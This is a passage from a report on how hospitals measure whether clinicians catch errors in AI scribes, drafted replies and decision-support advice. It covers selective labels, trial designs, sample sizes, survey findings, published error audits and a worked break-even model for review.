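A later version of the tool gave its advice automatically and coloured the most serious warnings red. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this version in the randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cites, and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Experts examined 1,000 red alerts, whether or not the clinical officer had followed the advice, and rated the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinical officers had followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

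The experts considered the clinical officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinical officers refused the advice in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 they had followed it at least in part. Following up only the refusals would therefore have missed at least two thirds of the unjustified responses.

### Sicker patients and unseen outcomes

Comparing patients' outcomes after acceptances and overrides can be badly misleading. Suppose an AI system recommends sending 1,000 emergency patients home. Clinicians agree in 800 cases and admit the other 200, mostly because those patients look sicker or have something unusual about them. Over the next 30 days, 16 of the 800 patients sent home (2%) and 20 of the 200 admitted (10%) deteriorate seriously.

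The clinicians chose sicker patients to admit, so the 200 they admitted would probably have done worse than the other 800 anyway. The fivefold difference in outcomes therefore doesn't show that overriding the AI is more dangerous than accepting its advice. To judge the overrides, the hospital needs to know how many of those 200 would have deteriorated at home. The table shows three possibilities.

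| Of the 200, would have deteriorated at home | Total deteriorating with review | Total with AI alone | Effect of the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 | 46 | prevented 10 |
| 20 | 36 | 36 | none |
| 10 | 36 | 26 | caused 10 |

The hospital's records would look exactly the same in all three cases. This is the problem of selective labels: an outcome is seen only under the decision actually taken. (The last row isn't far-fetched, since patients can fall or catch infections in hospital.)

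The 800 accepted recommendations don't affect the comparison of totals, because AI alone would have sent those patients home too. They do affect the catch rate. Some of the 16 who deteriorated at home might have done well in hospital, but the records can't show which.

The hospital could compare patients with similar recorded severity. That removes some of the bias, but it can't adjust for things that clinicians notice and don't record.

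The hospital also can't assume that clinicians override more often for sicker patients. In an emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors overrode 57.1% of drug alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. Overriding a drug alert means going ahead despite a warning, so doctors may have been more cautious with fragile patients. In that setting, a simple comparison of patient outcomes would make overrides look safer than they are.

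### Asking experts to judge the decisions

The most practical remedy is to have experts read a random sample of overrides and acceptances and judge whether each decision was right for that patient. Differences in how sick the patients were then distort the comparison less. The earlier advice on harm grades and independent raters also applies.

Experts who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was foreseeable. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assessed AI systems on 300 cases replayed stage by stage, and set rules to limit this hindsight bias. Raters had to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time and accept any clinically defensible alternative. They could not penalise a missed diagnosis before the evidence supported it, and they could call a decision moderately or severely harmful only if they could name a credible consequence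 for that patient.

The raters were given the final diagnosis because it can reveal risks that clinicians missed. A hospital could use this information and still get judgements free of hindsight by asking experts to judge each case before they learn the outcome and again afterwards. If many judgements change, hindsight is probably having a large effect.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happened after someone corrected an AI system's first error. Explained corrections resolved 73.6% of the errors, while telling the system to reconsider without explaining why resolved 24.8%. However, new and potentially unsafe decisions followed 30.2% of the explained corrections and 19.7% of the unexplained rejections. If a hospital's AI revises the rest of its plan after an override, the experts should therefore read the next few decisions too.

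Experts who have only the chart lack the information it leaves out. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used assessments from physicians who also saw the patients. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics then treated the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which had AI assistance.

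Abaluck and colleagues also used laboratory tests for common conditions. Testing everyone in a sample, whatever the health worker or the AI suspected, shows who had the condition. This removes the problem of selective labels for diagnoses, but it doesn't show how an untreated patient would have fared with treatment.

The main limit of expert judgement is that experts have to guess what would have happened under a different decision. They can say that admitting a patient was reasonable, but they don't know how the patient would have fared at home.

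### Comparing reviewers who override at different rates

A hospital that assigns cases to clinicians by rota may already have something close to an experiment. Two clinicians will see similar patients, and one may override the AI much more often than the other. A researcher can compare outcomes between the two clinicians for all their patients, including those for whom the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation.

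Say each of two clinicians reviews 1,000 cases in which the AI recommends discharge. One admits 100 patients and the other admits 300. Of the first clinician's patients, 50 deteriorate, and of the second's, 40 do. The effect of the extra overrides is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in override rates:

(0.04 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −0.05

On average, every 20 extra admissions prevented one serious deterioration. The sicker patients no longer distort the result, because both clinicians started with the same mix of patients.

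The calculation works only if the rota is close to random, which it isn't if senior doctors take the difficult cases. The clinicians must also affect outcomes only through their overrides. If the more cautious clinician is also better at choosing drugs, the estimated effect of admission will include that benefit. The result is easiest to interpret if the clinician who admits more patients would also have admitted everyone the other did.

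The result applies only to the 200 or so patients on whom the clinicians differ, not to every override. Extending the line to a clinician who never overrides gives an estimate of 55 deteriorations per 1,000 with AI alone. That estimate may be too low, because the first 100 overrides probably include the most obvious cases and prevent more harm than the next 200.

Researchers have used this approach for bail decisions. Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have committed new offences if released. But lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained, and those cases provide part of the missing information. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used these differences between judges and compared judges with the algorithm by studying the cases in which judges overrode it. They measured misconduct among released defendants.

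A hospital would probably need more than two clinicians and far more than 2,000 cases. Reliably detecting a difference between 5% and 4% takes about 6,700 patients in each group.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

Researchers can avoid relying on the rota by randomly choosing the cases in which the clinician sees the AI's recommendation. The clinician makes the final decision every time, so this is possible even where the law requires a human to decide. The framework that Ben-Michael and colleagues built around this design has three assumptions:

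- **Single-blinding:** the patient doesn't know whether the clinician saw a recommendation, so it can affect the outcome only through the clinician's decision.
- **Unconfoundedness:** chance decides which cases come with a recommendation, perhaps with different odds for different recorded types of case.
- **Overlap:** every type of case has some chance of being in either group.

A well-run trial guarantees the last two conditions. The first fails if a clinician tells a patient the AI's output and the patient behaves differently as a result.

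The aim is to compare how often clinicians make the wrong decision with and without AI. In the discharge example, the possible mistakes are sending home a patient who then deteriorates and admitting one who would have been fine at home. The hospital can count only the first kind, because it never sees how an admitted patient would have done at home. Suppose the trial has 1,000 patients in each group.

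| | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sent home and stayed well | 660 | 705 |
| Sent home and deteriorated | 40 | 35 |
| Admitted | 300 | 260 |

Because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of patients who would be fine at home. In either group, clinicians either sent those patients home or admitted them unnecessarily. Clinicians with AI sent home 45 more patients who stayed well, so they must have made 45 fewer unnecessary admissions. In general:

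change in unnecessary admissions = correct discharges without AI − correct discharges with AI

Clinicians with AI also sent home five fewer patients who deteriorated, so they made 50 fewer mistakes per 1,000 patients. The hospital still doesn't know how many unnecessary admissions there were, because a drop of 45 could be from 200 to 155 or from 280 to 235.

The same reasoning doesn't work for AI alone, because no group of patients received whatever the AI recommended. The hospital can only work out a range. Suppose that, in the group with AI, clinicians sent home 40 patients whom the AI would have admitted. If 30 of them stayed well and ten deteriorated, following the AI would have added 30 mistakes and avoided ten.

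Clinicians also admitted 80 patients whom the AI would have sent home, and nobody knows how those patients would have done at home. Following the AI would have avoided another 80 mistakes if they had all stayed well, or added 80 if they had all deteriorated. AI alone could therefore have made anything from 60 fewer mistakes to 100 more.

The range narrows when clinicians agree with the AI more often. With ten such patients instead of 80, AI alone would have made between ten and 30 more mistakes, and the hospital would know that review helped. Data from the group without AI can sometimes narrow the range further, because clinicians there may have sent similar patients home.

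The design gives a precise answer about whether AI helps clinicians but only a range for whether clinicians improve on AI, which is a limitation for a hospital interested in sign-off. It also counts anyone who would deteriorate at home as a patient who should be admitted, even if admission would have made no difference.

The range can still be informative. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their trial of cash bail in Dane County, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The risk tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation. Decisions by Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person, were also harsher than the judge's. The trial took place in a court, so these results are only weak evidence about clinicians.

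The preferred system also depends on which mistakes matter more. When the outcome was failure to appear in court, the data clearly favoured the judge alone over the tool alone only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. A hospital would similarly have to weigh an unnecessary admission against a missed deterioration.

### When clinicians get used to the AI

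Seeing an AI's advice for one patient seems likely to change how a clinician treats the next. Clinicians may come to trust the AI too much, tire of its alerts, or learn when it is reliable. Trials that randomise individual cases usually assume that no such change occurs. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with these changes.

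Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. Suppose 10% of patients have a complication when their clinicians have never used the AI, 7% when clinicians first use it, 9% after six months of use, and 12% if the hospital then takes it away.

| Effect | Comparison | Change in complications |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | first use against never | −3 points |
| Habituation | six months of use against first use | +2 points |
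| Global | six months of use against never | −1 point |
| Skilling | taken away after six months against never | +2 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short trial would show a benefit of three points, but only one would last.

Randomising by patient for six months might not help, because clinicians who see the AI's advice for half their patients may come to depend on it for the rest. In the extreme case, the trial would compare 9% with 12% and again show a benefit of three points. Wang and Baiocchi show mathematically that this design gives biased results if clinicians become too trusting, grow tired of alerts or slowly learn when to rely on the algorithm.

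The proposed *stepped double wedge* design randomises clinicians instead of patients. Some always have the AI, some never do, some start at different times, and some stop at different times. Comparing clinicians who have just started with long-term users shows the effect of habituation, and those who have just stopped show whether skills have declined. The results are less precise for a given number of clinicians. A hospital that only wants the global effect may do better with two groups, one that always has the AI and one that never does.

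Sign-off can change in the same way. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the first week may catch 40% after months of mostly good drafts. A hospital could stagger the start of its AI tool across clinicians and compare new and experienced users in the same week, when both would be reviewing output from the same version of the model. Wang and Baiocchi's formulas assume that the algorithm stays fixed and recommends a single action, so they don't strictly cover a language model that the supplier keeps updating.

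### How many patients it takes

Serious harm is rare in most settings, so studies of it have to be large. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial for about 9,000 consultations, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to check for these outcomes.

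The rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Based on this trial, a large benefit or harm is unlikely, but a modest benefit is quite possible.

The trial could show even less about the worst outcomes. Only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other were hospitalised or died. Simulations run after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in events this rare would require more than 100,000 patients.

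A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The table applies it to a review that halves the rate of harm.

| Harm without review | Harm with review | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
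| 0.01% | 0.005% | 471,000 |

These numbers don't allow for the design effect, which Agweyu and colleagues assumed to be 1.5, or for patients who drop out.

If 20 clinicians each sign 15 outputs a day, all for different patients, they would need 314 working days to reach the 94,000 patients in the third row and more than 12 years to reach the number in the last row. A single hospital can't wait that long to learn about its rarest harms. It can instead pool its data with other hospitals, or measure errors that could cause such harm and have experts judge how likely each error was to cause it.

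## What hospital evaluations have and have not measured

Few hospitals could run a trial with tens of thousands of patients, but many have evaluated their AI tools in smaller ways. They have mostly measured how often clinicians use the tools, how much time the tools save and whether clinicians like them. Only a few published evaluations count the errors that remain after a clinician signs, and most of those evaluations are simulations or concern older technology.

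### Scribes and drafted replies

Hospitals buy AI scribes to reduce paperwork, and they have mainly studied whether the scribes do so. *For the record* covers 57 studies of AI-assisted documentation published between 2015 and 2025. Studies of scribes in daily use typically report time spent in notes, after-hours work and burnout. In one trial in ordinary practice, only one of two commercial scribes reduced time in notes compared with usual care, and the changes were modest. Most of the other studies compared clinicians before and after they got a scribe, without a control group. In the largest multi-site survey, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%.

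Measures of time saved and clinician burnout don't depend on whether an AI scribe's notes are right. A clinician who signs every draft without reading it will save the most time and may well feel less burnt out, so a hospital that judges its scribe on these measures could mistake careless review for success.

Pilots of drafted replies have a similar gap. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list the outcome measures of 23 studies. Five of these were pilots in which clinicians could send the drafts to real patients:

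- English and colleagues found that clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts.
- Garcia and colleagues found that clinicians used 20% of drafts on average and reported less exhaustion, but spent no less time on messages.
- Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies.
- Afshar and colleagues found that clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.
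- Yan and colleagues found that most clinicians wanted to keep the tool, and 72% believed it could reduce their mental load.

Together, the five pilots covered more than 50,000 drafts and replies. Hu and colleagues list no outcome measure for them that counts errors in the replies clinicians sent. If the clinicians had reviewed about as well as those in the earlier example, scoring about 600 drafts and final versions, roughly 1% of the total, would have been enough for the paired comparison described there.

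*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published up to September 2025. Most used simulated or de-identified messages. Common measures included message length and edit distance, neither of which can give a catch rate.

Some simulations did look for errors in the drafts. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial scribes on 11 scripted consultations based on real ones. Of the 44 draft notes, 31 contained a total of 127 errors, 88 of which were omissions. The residents who played the physician also searched the drafts for errors, so the 127 includes only errors they noticed. Calculating the share they caught would have required someone else to list the errors independently.

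Hu and colleagues also describe a simulation by Tailor and colleagues that compared AI alone with AI plus clinician. Retina specialists answered 21 questions, some from scratch and some by editing a GPT-4 draft. Raters scored the edited replies higher for quality than those from any AI model and those the specialists wrote from scratch. This is encouraging for review, but the specialists weren't working through a full inbox, and a quality score doesn't show which errors they removed or introduced.

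### The evaluations sorted by what they measured

The table includes some evaluations from earlier sections. "Live" means that clinicians were treating real patients.

| Measure | Evaluation | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | English and colleagues, drafted replies | live | clinicians used 12% of drafts |
| Time | trial of two scribes in *For the record* | live | one of the two beat usual care |
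| Burnout | largest scribe survey in *For the record* | live | 50.6% before, 29.4% after |
| Satisfaction | Yan and colleagues, drafted replies | live | most clinicians wanted to keep the tool |
| Edits | pilot at Davis, scribe | live | median of 9% of words changed |
| Draft errors | Biro, scribes | simulated | errors in 31 of 44 drafts |
| Errors surviving sign-off | Zhou and colleagues, dictated notes | live | 21 clinically significant errors in 217 notes |
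| Errors surviving sign-off | Biro and colleagues, drafted replies | simulated | physicians missed about two thirds of erroneous drafts |
| Errors surviving sign-off | Song, Park and colleagues (2025), discharge notes | simulated | one of six physicians left in an invented procedure |
| False corrections | *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, chest X-rays | hypothetical review | 7 to 29 of 106 correct answers made wrong |
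| AI alone against the edited version | Song and colleagues, discharge notes | simulated | drafts scored slightly higher for correctness |
| AI alone against the edited version | Tailor and colleagues, drafted replies | simulated | edited replies scored higher for quality |
| Patient outcomes | Agweyu and colleagues, advice to clinicians | live | treatment failure 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Patient outcomes | Wong and colleagues, drug alerts | live | 11 adverse drug events after 1,418 overrides |

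The data on use, time, burnout, satisfaction and edits all come from software logs or questionnaires in live care, while most of the error counts come from simulations. None of the table's evaluations of scribes, drafted replies or discharge notes reports a false-correction rate. The only false-correction figures are the hypothetical ones calculated earlier for radiologists.

The two studies of patient outcomes didn't measure what clinician review adds, because neither had a group of patients for whom the AI's output took effect without review.

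### The emergency discharge notes

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* came closest to comparing AI alone with the signed version of the same note. Song and colleagues adapted a small language model to draft discharge notes at a 2,400-bed hospital in Seoul and tested it on 50 past cases in a copy of the hospital's record system.

Six emergency physicians first wrote a note for every case from scratch. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases, presented in a different order. This produced 300 notes of each kind. Three other emergency physicians then scored both kinds and the unedited drafts from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

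| | Written from scratch | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Song and colleagues mainly conclude that AI helped the physicians. Edited drafts scored better than notes written from scratch, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Judging the review itself requires comparing the edited drafts with the unedited ones. Editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct, and left their average usefulness about the same.

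The study provides only weak evidence that editing made the notes less correct, and none that it made them more correct. The raters scored each of the 50 drafts six times, once for each physician, so they may have started to recognise them. When the researchers used only the first score for each case, the edited notes were still more concise, but the other differences were no longer significant. The raters' scores for correctness were also not very consistent with one another (0.39, where 1 is perfect).

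Rare, serious errors also have little effect on average scores. The researchers checked the 50 drafts and found invented content in one, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. Even if removing it had raised the correctness scores of those five notes from the lowest possible to the highest, the average across 300 notes would have risen by only 0.07, which small losses elsewhere could easily cancel out.

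Five out of six is a catch rate of 83%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. That interval covers only physicians' responses to this one error, and a different invented detail might have been much easier or harder to spot. The physicians had also written their own note for the same patient earlier in the session, so they resembled a doctor who had treated the patient and would know whether there was a splint. But they weren't in the middle of a busy shift.

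The check also found six omissions. Song and colleagues looked for the missing facts in the notes that physicians had written from scratch. Of the 36 relevant notes, 21 left out the same fact. They take this to mean that the facts were not very important. That may be right, but physicians can also forget important things. The physicians who wrote the other 15 notes thought the fact worth recording, but the researchers did not check whether they put it back when they edited the draft. Doing so would have provided a small test of the catch rate for omissions.

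The edited notes were more useful than the unedited drafts when emergency physicians had managed the patient alone, but less useful when other specialists had been involved. The researchers don't establish why, and splitting 50 cases into groups makes chance differences more likely.

### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

In its account of how clinicians review drafts, *For the record* (September 2026) gives only one before-and-after error count, the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% mentioned earlier. Zhou and colleagues published these figures in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2018. The notes date from 2016, years before hospitals had scribes based on language models.

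The study covered 144 physicians at two US health systems, in Boston and Colorado. Students supervised by two practising physicians transcribed the recorded dictation again to create a reference. Two annotators then marked differences between the reference and each version of the note, and two physicians decided which errors were clinically significant. An error counted as significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

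| | Software draft | After transcriptionist | After physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |

Transcriptionists account for about 96% of the reduction in clinically significant errors, and physicians for about 4%. A hospital that replaces its transcriptionists with an AI scribe loses the check that produced nearly all of that reduction. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that moving all the editing to clinicians could increase errors if they could not review their notes properly.

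The physicians' own contribution was still worthwhile. They must have removed at least 20 of the 41 clinically significant errors that reached them, or 49%. The true catch rate could be as high as 100%, because the totals don't show whether the physicians also introduced errors.

One error that remained in a signed note involved oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The physician had dictated instructions to take it every four hours as needed, but the software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. Another signed note recorded a patient's groin mass as a "grown mass".

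Even the physicians' share of the improvement may not carry over to AI scribes. Speech-recognition software is designed to reproduce what the physician said, whereas an AI scribe selects which parts of a conversation to include. In addition, the reference standard was the physician's own dictation, so a symptom that the patient mentioned but the physician forgot to dictate would not count as an omission. The students also used the transcriptionists' version as a guide when they listened to the recordings, which may have made the transcriptionists look a little better than they were.

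### What US hospitals report about their own tests

Most hospitals never publish an evaluation, so surveys are the best guide to what they test. The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology every year. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) summarises Paige Nong and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 responses, published in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

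Federal researchers got higher figures from the same survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI tested for accuracy in 2023 and 73% tested for bias. The figures differ probably because Nong and colleagues counted only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. By that standard, Chang and colleagues get 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias.

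| Share of hospitals with predictive AI that tested for ... | 2023, any models | 2024, any models | 2023, all or most models | 2024, all or most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| performance after launch | not asked | 79% | not asked | 58% |

These figures may slightly overstate hospitals' testing. Hospitals reported on their own testing, nobody checked their answers, and only about half of those invited responded in 2024. Another 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias, even though the chief information officer usually filled in the survey.

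The figures also predate most hospitals' use of AI scribes. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. AI helped interpret medical images in 55% of hospitals, drafted messages to patients in 42% and drafted discharge summaries in 34%.

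In its 2026 survey form, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks separately what share of their generative AI tools hospitals have evaluated for accuracy, for bias, and, after launch, for "accuracy, bias or impact". The form's example of accuracy is the "usefulness of generated text". A useful draft can still contain a wrong dose, so a hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated its AI scribe for accuracy without counting errors.

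The survey form has no question about clinician review. A hospital that had scored every AI draft but never looked at a signed note could answer "all models" to the question about accuracy. It would know its AI's error rate, but not its clinicians' catch rate or false-correction rate. To measure how common this is, the next version of the survey could include a question about the share of AI tools for which the hospital has tested whether clinicians remove the errors.

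### What hospitals are asked to measure

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, so its advice is influential. In September 2025, it worked with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that develops standards for AI in health care, to publish *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI tools, compare outputs with known values, track relevant outcomes and report harmful events. The guidance doesn't recommend measuring how often clinicians catch the AI's errors or make correct outputs wrong.

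Comparing AI outputs with known values measures the AI without clinician review. Reports of harmful events and near misses could include some drafts that a clinician corrected just in time, but very few errors that clinicians missed.

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also advise checking tools more often if they inform clinical decisions, and only periodically if they "simply help" with administration or documentation. This is a reasonable way to ration effort, but it suits scribes poorly because their errors can be as dangerous as the invented aspirin allergy described earlier.

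In 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification based on the guidance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, one of its five areas covers monitoring and validating safety performance. A hospital could include a catch rate there. But the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman says the certification assesses an organisation's governance, not individual products or uses. A hospital could therefore have excellent governance without knowing whether its clinicians catch the scribe's mistakes.

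DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, recommends that researchers report how far users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its recommendations, and what significant errors occurred. Following it would give readers a much better description of how clinicians used a tool, but researchers would still need a reference standard to calculate a catch rate.

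The UK and US rules described earlier depend on whether a clinician reviews the output, or can review it, not on how many errors the review removes.

### Why so few evaluations measure review

Cost is the best-supported explanation for why evaluations measure time and use more often than errors. Logs record time and use at almost no cost, but counting errors requires paying skilled people to check notes against recordings or charts. Zhou and colleagues had two people mark errors independently in only 33 of their 651 note versions because the work took so long. Each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the Joint Commission's guidance, describes continuous monitoring as perhaps one of the most resource-intensive hospital tasks.

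In 2024, 76% of surveyed hospitals that belonged to a larger system had tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Large systems can share specialist staff and spread the cost of testing, which may explain the gap, although they may also differ from independent hospitals in other ways.

Hospitals may also skip these tests because nobody requires them. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong's team suggested this reason, along with cost, a lack of technical staff and financial incentives, and a tendency to underestimate harm. The team was discussing tests of predictive models, and the hospitals did not give these reasons themselves. The Joint Commission's guidance makes the lack of a requirement a more plausible reason in the case of clinician review,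 since a hospital could follow all of the guidance without measuring a catch rate.

Suppliers' control of the data is an obstacle in some places. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals that use AI to draft messages to patients get it only from the company that supplies their health record. That company's software usually determines whether the unedited draft is saved. In the Davis pilot, the hospital relied on the supplier for its edit figures and got them for only about an eighth of the notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used their record supplier's models.

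But dependence on a supplier can't be the whole explanation. In the 2024 survey, 80% of hospitals with the market-leading record system had tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals with other systems. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine also had nearly 100,000 pairs of drafts and final texts, but not the recordings needed to tell which version was right.

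Some estimates are imprecise because the pilots were small. Song and colleagues used one invented procedure and six physicians, too few to estimate a catch rate precisely. The five pilots of drafted replies had more than enough messages for an error count, so size doesn't explain why they lack one.

Hospitals and suppliers may also choose measures that help to justify the purchase. The focus on time and burnout fits this explanation, since scribes are supposed to improve both, but it would also fit if researchers used the data that were easiest to get. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to check whether hospitals planned to count errors but dropped the idea, or counted them but left out the results. None of the reviews and surveys described here does this.

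Suppliers' incentives may differ by product. K Health, which paid for the Cedars-Sinai comparison, benefits from evidence that its AI does better than physicians. A scribe company has less to gain, and if its product escapes device regulation in the UK because a clinician checks every draft, evidence that the check often fails would be unwelcome. This is a guess about motives, and it doesn't explain why university hospitals with no stake in a product so rarely measure review.

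Fear of lawsuits has the least evidence. It isn't among the reasons that the Association of Health Care Journalists reports from Nong's team. A hospital's lawyers might still worry, because if an audit found that clinicians missed two thirds of the errors and the hospital changed nothing, an injured patient's lawyer would want to see that audit. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend sharing safety events confidentially, for example through federally listed Patient Safety Organizations, which might reassure some hospitals. An interview study with hospital lawyers and safety officers would be needed to show whether fear of lawsuits is what stops hospitals.

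## Deciding whether to keep, change or drop the review

If a hospital knows how often its AI makes errors, how often its clinicians catch them, and how often they wrongly change correct outputs, it can work out what the review achieves and compare that with other uses of the same time. Few hospitals have all three numbers, so the example here is invented.

### An invented hospital

The hospital's AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes a month, and 3% of the drafts contain an error serious enough to count. Clinicians spend 45 seconds reviewing each draft. They catch 35% of the errors, about the same share as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and introduce errors into 0.2% of the correct drafts. Later, the supplier releases a model with an error rate of 0.5%, and the clinicians review its drafts exactly as before.

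| Per month | 3% of drafts wrong | 0.5% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 300 | 50 |
| Errors removed | 105 | 17.5 |
| Errors introduced | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| Net errors removed | about 86 | about −2 |
| Review time | 125 hours | 125 hours |

With the first model, clinicians spend roughly 87 minutes for each net error they remove. With the second, they spend the same 125 hours and leave about two more notes wrong than if they had signed everything unread. The hospital now has about 52 wrong notes each month instead of 214, but the whole improvement comes from the change of model.

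Somewhere between the two error rates, review stops helping. It breaks even when it removes as many errors as it introduces:

*e*·*d* = (1−*e*)·*s*

Adding *e*·*s* to both sides gives *e*·(*d*+*s*) = *s*, so the break-even error rate is:

*e* = *s*/(*d*+*s*) = 0.002/0.352 ≈ 0.57%

The review breaks even when about one draft in 176 is wrong. If clinicians catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, the real break-even rate is higher.

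### How uncertain rates and unequal harms move the results

Suppose clinicians caught 21 of 60 seeded errors, as in the earlier audit example, and introduced errors into two of 1,000 correct drafts. The 95% intervals are 24% to 48% for the catch rate and about 0.05% to 0.73% for the false-correction rate. Each row of the table changes one assumption. In the last two rows, the results are in units of harm, where one unit is the harm from one error of the less harmful kind.

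| Assumption | Net gain at 3% | Net gain at 0.5% | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 86 | −2 | 0.57% |
| Catch rate of 24% | 53 | −8 | 0.83% |
| Catch rate of 48% | 125 | 4 | 0.41% |
| False-correction rate of 0.05% | 100 | 13 | 0.14% |
| False-correction rate of 0.73% | 34 | −55 | 2.0% |
| Introduced errors three times as harmful | 47 | −42 | 1.7% |
| Removed errors three times as harmful | 296 | 33 | 0.19% |

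At an error rate of 3%, review helps in every row. The gain would almost vanish if the catch rate and the false-correction rate were both at their worst limits, but that is unlikely. At 0.5%, whether review helps depends on the assumption. The false-correction rate moves the break-even point more than the catch rate does, so a hospital near that point should test its clinicians on a larger number of correct drafts.

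Weighting errors by harm changes the break-even formula to *s*·*g*/(*d*·*h* + *s*·*g*), where *h* is the average harm of an error that review removes and *g* is the average harm of an error it introduces. If clinicians mostly catch wrong doses and mostly introduce minor slips, review can reduce the total harm to patients even if it leaves slightly more notes wrong than there would be without it.

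All three rates must also use the same definition of an error. The three-scribe audit by Fox and colleagues showed how much the error rate can change with the standard used. If a hospital took its error rate from a lenient count and its catch rate from an audit of serious errors, its break-even rate would be meaningless.

Time is harder to compare with errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting how serious the average error must be to change the decision, so that readers can apply their own view of how serious errors are. For the invented hospital's first model, that threshold is 87 minutes of staff time. The review saves more time than it uses if the average error that reaches the record takes longer than that to put right, before counting any harm to the patient.

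The same reasoning gives a break-even error rate that includes time. If a review takes *t* minutes and an error costs *c* minutes later, it is:

*e* = (*s* + *t*/*c*)/(*d* + *s*)

If each error wastes ten hours, the invented hospital's review breaks even at an error rate of 0.92%. If each error wastes only one hour, the break-even rate is 4.1%, and reviewing even the first model's outputs isn't worth the time.

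### How long a review should take

Lijo, an independent researcher, also models how checking effort should respond to the error rate. The model treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is:

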